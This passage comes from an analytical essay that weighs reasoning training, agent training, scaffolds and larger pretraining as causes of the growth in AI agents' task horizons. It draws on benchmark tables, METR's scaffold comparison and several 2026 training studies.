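| SWE-bench Verified, one fix without running tests | 36.6% | 51.8% |
| τ²-bench, telecom customer service | 32.5% | 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | 84.0% | 89.0% |

K2's lead is much larger on agent tasks than on mathematics and logic. With the usual slope of 0.6, an increase from 38.8% to 65.8% corresponds to about 1.9 doublings of the horizon. R1's 7-point gain over V3 on the same test corresponds to about half a doubling.

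But K2 and V3 have different base models, and K2's was already better at mathematics and simple programming. The first two rows of the table show that access to tools raised K2's score by 14 points and V3's by only 2. A better base model would probably have raised K2's scores both with and without tools, so the extra gain from tools suggests that agent training had an effect of its own. This isn't proof, because a better base model may also make better use of tools.

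On ZebraLogic, both models in the table beat o1's earlier score of 81.0% without a long-thinking mode, though the test settings may have differed. But K2 had practiced logic puzzles during reinforcement learning, and V3 had learned partly from a reasoning model's output. Both could also write up to 8,192 tokens, enough for a fairly long chain of thought. Their scores suggest that outcome-based reinforcement learning can improve deduction without chains of thought as long as R1's.

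### Adding long thinking to tool use

Later models from both companies think at length between tool calls. Kimi says K2 Thinking can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help, and reports a score of 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified. That is 5.5 points above K2, or about 0.4 doublings. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 49.5% to 94.5%.

DeepSeek began V3.2's post-training with examples of reasoning without tools and examples of tool use without reasoning. It wrote prompts that asked the model to do both at once. The model managed this only occasionally, but often enough for reinforcement learning to build on. DeepSeek also stopped deleting the model's earlier thinking after each tool call, because the deletions made the model waste tokens redoing the same reasoning.

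DeepSeek tested V3.2 and V4-Pro on agent tasks with thinking on and off. These tests are much larger than the earlier one with Qwen3-8B and locked files. In the table, Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, MCP-Mark tests the use of software services, and HMMT is a mathematics competition. The last column converts each agent gain to doublings, again with a slope of 0.6, which may not be right for these benchmarks.

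| Model and test | Thinking off | Thinking on | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2, SWE-bench Verified | 72.1% | 73.1% | 0.1 |
| V3.2, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.1% | 46.4% | 0.6 |
| V3.2, MCP-Mark | 26.5% | 38.0% | 0.9 |
| V4-Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 80.6% | 0.7 |
| V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| V4-Pro, HMMT 2026 | 31.7% | 95.2% | – |

Thinking tripled V4-Pro's score in mathematics but less than doubled its score on every agent test in the table. Part of the difference comes from the test settings, since DeepSeek gave V4-Pro 8,000 tokens of context on mathematics with thinking off and 384,000 with thinking on. An agent may also need less thinking because it can run a test instead of working out the result.

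These gains probably understate what reasoning training contributed, because turning thinking off does not undo the training. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models separately, in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trained V4 to match the specialists' predictions on text that V4 had written. Skills from the mathematics specialist could therefore help V4 even when it does not think at length.

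DeepSeek could test the mathematics specialist as an agent and the coding specialist on deduction to measure transfer in both directions between closely related models.

### Does reasoning training improve agents?

If reasoning training caused the longer horizons, training a model to solve problems without tools should make it a better agent. R1's small gain over V3 suggests that the benefit is limited when a model has had little agent training.

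The Russian company Yandex came to a similar conclusion in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Yandex ended pretraining with a stage of long reasoning examples, which at first included no tool use. After the same fine-tuning on agent tasks, this model did substantially worse than a 35-billion-parameter Qwen base model on most agent benchmarks. Adding records of tool use during pretraining closed much of the gap, and Yandex's model then matched or beat Qwen's on some tasks.

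Yandex also compared two base models, one trained with the tool-use data and one without, after giving both the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model trained with the data learned more stably and ended up better. The comparison is useful evidence because that data was the intended difference between the models. But Yandex added reasoning and tool use by imitation, so the results may not hold for models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

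Reasoning examples may still have helped a lot in combination with agent data. Yandex's final stage included both, and it raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.0% to 54.2% when the same fine-tuning was applied afterward. In separate experiments, adding only the software-engineering records raised scores by 7 points on an internal test and 3 on another. The rest of the 23-point gain could come from the reasoning examples, other tool-use data or the combination. The experiments may not have used the same settings.

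DeepSeek's test of agent training with thinking turned off is more direct. Starting from a fine-tuned version of V3.2, it applied reinforcement learning only to generated agent tasks, such as planning a trip with a set of search tools. Scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use (τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe), and the gains did not require practice at long reasoning.

Reinforcement learning on only coding and web search did not improve those three scores. Even agent training does not reliably carry over from one kind of tool use to another, so it is less surprising that training on mathematics carries over weakly.

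### Does agent training improve reasoning?

In the SWE-RL experiment, training Llama only on software repair problems raised its MATH score from 63.2% to 73.7%, but most of that gain reflected answer formatting. The original model often gave its answer in the wrong format. When Wei and colleagues also accepted a second common format, the original model scored 70.9%, which reduced the gain to 2.8 points.

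Formatting also explains much of the gain in software repair. After reinforcement learning, the model repaired 34.8% of the bugs, up from 5.4%, but the share of its answers in the right format also rose, from 12.2% to 95.6%. Among correctly formatted answers, the original model was right about 44% of the time and the trained one about 36%, possibly because the original managed the format mainly on easier bugs. A version trained by imitation instead used the format just as reliably and repaired 29.6% of the bugs, so the 5-point difference between it and the reinforcement-trained model is a better guide to what reinforcement learning added.

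The gain was clearer on CRUXEval, where a model must predict a short program's output or find an input that would produce a given output. This is fairly close to deduction, because each line of the program may depend on earlier ones. Accuracy at predicting outputs rose from 61.9% to 75.5%. But the imitation version reached 75.1%, so practice with code seems to have mattered much more than the reward. Scores on BigCodeBench-Hard, a test of writing programs with existing libraries, did not change.

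*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports on models trained on agent tasks without any mathematics or science problems. Imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning left their reasoning scores on MATH-500 (a set of 500 MATH problems) and GPQA Diamond roughly unchanged. Scores improved only when the researchers added training in critical reasoning about actions.

*rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with a coding tool consistently beat training on chains of thought alone, often in fewer steps. But the model was solving mathematics problems, and it could still run code when tested. The result therefore shows that tools help with mathematics, but it doesn't show that learning to repair software deepens deduction.

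Reasoning training and agent training each seem to transfer only weakly to the other's tasks, although most of these experiments measured mathematics or coding skill and none measured deduction depth directly. If transfer to depth is also weak, reasoning training produced most of the gain in deduction depth, and agent training lengthened task horizons more than reasoning training did.

### Part of the cause or a rival to it

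The equations for depth and horizon can include agent training as a separate factor, A:

D = aR + eA + u

H = bR + fA + cD + v

The transfer studies suggest that e is small. DeepSeek's experiment with thinking turned off shows that f is positive for at least some kinds of tool use. R1's results suggest that the total effect of reasoning training on the horizon, b + ac, is modest when A is small.

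If the proposed cause is outcome-based reinforcement learning in general, it includes reinforcement learning on agent tasks, and the claim about task horizons becomes much easier to support. If the proposed cause is reasoning training alone, agent training is a competing explanation.

Suppose that agent training accounts for 1.6 of the 3.7 doublings between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning training for 0.7, and everything else for 1.4. These figures are invented, but 0.7 is similar to what thinking added on the agent tests above. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, which includes both kinds of training, would then be the main cause of the growth, accounting for 62% of it, though reasoning training alone would account for only 19%.

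The hypothesis here concerns reasoning training alone, so agent training counts as a rival explanation. The broader claim that one training method produced both gains may well be true, but it describes a weaker kind of common cause. Developers would have used that method to teach two largely separate skills, and neither gain would have depended much on the other.

Some training fits both categories. When V3.2 thinks at length while using tools and is rewarded for the result, it practices both skills at once. If agent training works much better on a model that already reasons well, removing either kind of training would eliminate much of the same gain. K2's imitation stage is also hard to classify. It was not reinforcement learning, but it kept only successful runs, so Bai and colleagues compare it to rejection sampling, which selects attempts by their results.

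Outsiders can't measure the real shares for the leading models. Even developers of open models keep the most important data private. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that generated tasks are central to agent training for Qwen3, Kimi K2, V3.2 and others, but that their developers have released neither the tasks nor detailed instructions for making them.

Gains are concentrated in work that can be checked. This is some indirect evidence that they come from outcome-based reinforcement learning rather than larger pretraining, which should also help with work that is hard to check. But it doesn't show whether reasoning training or agent training is responsible.

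Results on checkable tasks done without outside tools better distinguish the effects of agent training from those of reasoning training. The steady pace of progress on WeirdML supports agent training as the explanation, as does DeepSeek's finding that practice in coding and search did not help with other tools. But progress in mathematics sped up, so the evidence from tasks without tools is mixed. Plausibly, each kind of training helps mainly with tasks like those it uses.

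Like METR's older tasks, the agent tasks that DeepSeek generated are hard to solve but easy for a program to check. One requires a long search for a three-day trip plan with no repeated hotels or restaurants and a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Training on such tasks could considerably lengthen the time horizons METR measures but improve open-ended work much less.

The link to checkable work may weaken as training methods change. K2 also learned from its own comparisons of answers to open-ended requests, and DeepSeek trained V4 to grade hard-to-check work against written criteria. If these methods work well, reinforcement learning could begin to improve judgment too, and rapid progress on judgment tasks would no longer be evidence against reinforcement learning as the cause.

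## Better scaffolds and larger pretraining

While developers were adding reasoning and agent training, they also wrote better scaffolds and pretrained larger models. A better scaffold could lengthen task horizons without any change to the model. Larger pretraining is a more serious alternative explanation than better scaffolds because it could improve both deduction and agent work.

### What a scaffold does between two actions

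Scaffolds, which some researchers call harnesses, differ mostly in what happens between actions. The table describes four that METR has compared.

| Scaffold | Between two actions |
|---|---|
| ReAct | The model sees the result of its last action and chooses the next one |
| Triframe | One call to the model produces strategic advice, several parallel calls propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold runs the action with the highest rating |
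| Codex (OpenAI) | Much as in ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Usually as in ReAct, but the model can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps |

Suppose an agent is repairing the calendar program and the leap-year test fails. In ReAct, the model reads the error and writes its next command. In Triframe, the model gets advice, suggests several repairs and rates them all before the scaffold runs anything.

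Codex and Claude Code also give the model much longer instructions, which tell it to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic optimized these scaffolds for their own models. METR first built Triframe for o1-preview but has not tuned it or ReAct for any one developer's models.

### METR's test with the model held fixed

In February 2026, METR responded to suspicions that its plain scaffolds understated models' time horizons. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and it now reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To compare the horizons, it repeatedly drew random samples from the results (a method called bootstrapping) and counted how often each scaffold gave the longer horizon.

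For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples. This favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

These percentages don't show how large a difference the test could have missed. If the difference between two horizons has a standard error of half a doubling, the Claude Code result would mean a difference of about zero, give or take one doubling. The Codex result would mean that Codex shortened the horizon by about half a doubling, with a range from a loss of 1.5 doublings to a gain of 0.5. METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these two models.

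Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain why it did no better. But METR's versions of both products were rough, and METR thinks small changes, such as telling agents not to give up early, could help moderately. It also tested Codex with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which may work better there, though METR doubts that switching models would more than double the horizon.

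People also normally use these products interactively, checking the agent's work as it goes, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may be too prone to checking items off a list.

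The comparison slightly favors METR's scaffolds because it measures each developer's product against the better of METR's two scaffolds for that model. METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, and preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

Better scaffolds can't be the main cause of the growth METR has measured since 2024, because METR's scaffolds hardly changed over that time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most of the early models in a scaffold called Modular, with slight changes for o1-preview and o1. Modular is a simple loop very similar to ReAct. The horizon grew by 3.3 doublings from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 in ReAct, with almost the same scaffold design.

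### Larger comparisons from late 2026

Running the same agent twice on the same tasks gives somewhat different results, and most scaffold comparisons ignore this. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation by repeating some of each model's runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code and two open scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode.

On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as repeating a run, while switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the 12 differences between two scaffolds were no more than 5 percentage points, even allowing for error. At pass rates around 80%, 5 points correspond to about half a doubling of the horizon, using the usual slope of 0.6.

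Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. The number of the 45 hard tasks it solved differed from its usual result by at most one, so a year of scaffold work made no visible difference for that model.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found much larger effects. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands scaffold and 30% in PI, a difference of about 1.9 doublings. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 60% of the tasks there and 49% in OpenHands. Neither model did best on these tasks in its own developer's scaffold.

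Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much results vary between runs, but 27 points is probably too large to be noise. They traced many of the failures to specific faults. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a hung command can leave the agent waiting until the run ends, which happened in 34 runs across two benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and this ended 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept sending an incomplete edit.

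Liu and Han found such faults too. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, partly, it seems, because it stops when a response reaches the length limit, while Claude Code asks the model to continue. They also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That gap corresponds to about four doublings, more than the growth from o1-preview to Opus 4.5. A faulty scaffold can hide most of what a model can do, but well-made scaffolds seem to perform similarly.

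Scaffolds differ more in token use than in score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a result in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one scaffold and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens.

### When the scaffold matters more

Scaffolds probably mattered more for earlier models. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which weaker models were more sensitive to the scaffold. For example, R1 had trouble with tool calls, and METR noticeably improved R1's results with less than a week of adjustments.

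A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, also affects how much a scaffold can help. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one scaffold. One kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169, which is about 1.3 doublings. It also helped three other models without retuning.

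Many models from 2023 had context windows this small, so better handling of long records could have helped them a lot. Current models have much larger windows, so the same technique should help them less on tasks of the same length.

A scaffold may also partly substitute for thinking. When Liu and Han turned off thinking in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. If this pattern is real, the benefit of reasoning training depends on the scaffold. However, the 11-point drop amounts to only five of the 45 tasks.

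### Why scaffolds hardly affect deduction scores

On a deduction test without tools, the model reads one prompt and writes one response, so a scaffold has no commands to run, no errors to return and no long record to shorten. It could still collect several answers and have the model choose among them, but that is extra test-time computation, and repeated attempts did not prevent the decline on large logic puzzles.

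Adding tools would change what PROLONG measures. Its problems are Prolog programs, so an agent with a command line could run one in a Prolog interpreter and read the answer. The score would then measure whether the agent can use an interpreter rather than how long a deduction it can follow.

Better scaffolds therefore belong in v, the other influences on the task horizon, and hardly at all in u, the other influences on deduction depth. They could, by coincidence, have lengthened horizons in the same months that reasoning training deepened deduction, but they can't explain both gains.

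### What larger pretraining could add

More pretraining could increase both u and v. More text gives a model more examples of arguments, programming libraries and error messages. More parameters let it retain more of what it learns, and more layers let it do more sequential computation before each token. If the model then makes fewer mistakes per step, the benefit compounds over both long deductions and long agent tasks. In the running-total task, for example, larger models stayed accurate for more turns even without thinking.

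Larger pretraining, unlike better scaffolds, could therefore also be a common cause of both gains. It can't explain why R1 is better at deduction than V3, because the two share a base model. But many of the models that set records for task horizons may have had better base models than their predecessors.

### GPT-4.5

The clearest test is a model with much more pretraining and no reasoning training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, comes close. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes it as the company's largest language model, built by scaling up pretraining. Its post-training resembled GPT-4o's, which combined imitation of examples with reinforcement learning based on people's preferences.

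METR estimated GPT-4.5's horizon at around 30 minutes. METR's later estimates are 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o and 39.2 for o1, so GPT-4.5 was about 1.7 doublings above GPT-4o and 0.4 below o1. GPT-4.5 was about level with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 29 minutes. On these figures, larger pretraining and the other changes in GPT-4.5 produced about four fifths of o1's gain over GPT-4o, measured in doublings.

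This is good evidence that pretraining can lengthen horizons, but the comparison is rough. METR had a week with an earlier version of the model and ran only quick experiments. METR used a scaffold optimized for o1, while GPT-4o's estimate came from a simpler one. Nearly all of the gain also falls within Fithian's range of 2 to 30 minutes, where doubling the horizon is easy.

GPT-4.5 also differs from GPT-4o in more than pretraining. OpenAI used new training techniques, some of which rely on data derived from smaller models. If those models included reasoning models, GPT-4.5 may have indirectly learned something from reasoning training, as V3 did.

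Even so, the result counts against pretraining as the only cause. o1 had a longer horizon than GPT-4.5, even though it came out earlier and was smaller (OpenAI calls GPT-4.5 its largest model). On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly, o1 55% and GPT-4o 28%. Knowledge of this kind therefore isn't enough to determine how long a task an agent can finish.

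In its system card, OpenAI credits reasoning training with progress on complex science and logic problems, and larger pretraining with more accurate knowledge and fewer invented facts. If that is right, larger pretraining contributed less to deduction depth than to agent work, where knowing a library or recognizing an error message saves many steps. But this is a developer's description of its own products, not a measurement of either ability.

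OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its "last non-chain-of-thought model", according to Axios' *GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), though GPT-4.1, which also doesn't produce a long chain of thought, followed in April. Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes former OpenAI executive Bob McGrew as arguing that o1 was better on most problems, so pretraining was not the best use of computation in 2025. Mark Chen of OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 had performed as expected and showed that scaling still worked.

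Both could be right, because McGrew's point is that reasoning training can be the cheaper way to improve a model, even if larger pretraining also helps. Its low cost makes it a more likely explanation for rapid growth, since developers could expand it quickly.

Transformer also reports that Anthropic almost matched the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 without relying on reasoning models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the company's progress mainly to post-training. If that applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its gain of 2.2 doublings over Claude 3 Opus is better evidence for agent training or other post-training than for larger pretraining.

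### Stronger base models gain more from reinforcement learning

Every reasoning model has had both pretraining and reasoning training, although comparing GPT-4.5 with o1 treats them as alternatives. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied the two together, using chess to keep the experiments affordable. They pretrained small models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO, rewarding a model only if it got every move in the solution right. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

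Their results fit the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

where R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt and C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning. C₀ is a fixed reference amount. L is the pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen games better. N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the score at the reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

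Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and this link grew stronger with more reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining data also improved faster, so pretraining raised both f and g. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained versions of a billion-parameter language model, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, on mathematics.

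Measuring scores in percentages could exaggerate this interaction. Suppose reinforcement learning multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.25. A weak model would go from 10% to 20%, and a stronger one from 40% to 60%. The stronger model gains twice as many points from the same proportional improvement in odds.

The chess models also did not learn to look further ahead. In the two training runs that the researchers examined most closely, the models considered more alternatives at each move and chose better moves, but their deepest lines of play stayed about the same length. They still struggled with solutions longer than five moves. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning alone does not deepen deduction, though the two models were tiny, with 20 and 50 million parameters.

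Reinforcement learning did extend reasoning in a study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations let the model solve more problems of that length within 128 attempts, and more with 15 to 20 operations too. On the shorter problems it had already learned, reinforcement learning improved only its accuracy with few attempts. (The count includes operations on separate branches, so it isn't exactly deduction depth.)

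A second experiment shows how much this depends on pretraining. The researchers pretrained models on problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and added a few two-operation problems from another setting. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on long and short problems in both settings. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve long problems there. At 1%, they improved even on problems with 20 operations.

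A difference in scale can't easily explain that result. The models needed some experience with the second setting before reinforcement learning could help, and two-operation examples were enough.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model learns to predict text from harder, more relevant problems. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Developers such as Yandex have added similar material late in pretraining. If others did so when they introduced reasoning training, some of the gains that seem to come from it also depended on this preparation.

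### Dividing the credit when both are necessary

Suppose that larger pretraining alone would add one doubling to a model's horizon, reasoning training alone would add half a doubling, and the two together would add three. Leaving out reasoning training would remove two of the three doublings, or 67% of the gain. Leaving out the larger pretraining would remove 2.5, or 83%. The shares add up to 150% because 1.5 doublings appear only when a model has both, so they count toward both shares. There is no correct way to divide those 1.5 doublings between the two.

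On these invented figures, both would count as the main cause, so evidence that pretraining matters a great deal does not refute the strong claim. Refuting it would take evidence that the better base models would have produced most of the growth without reasoning training.

GPT-4.5's horizon was about 3.3 times as long as GPT-4o's, and o1's was about 4.3 times as long. If pretraining and reasoning training don't interact, these gains should multiply, and a model with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o1's reasoning training would have a horizon of roughly 128 minutes. Only OpenAI could test such a model, but a much longer horizon would suggest that each kind of training makes the other more effective.
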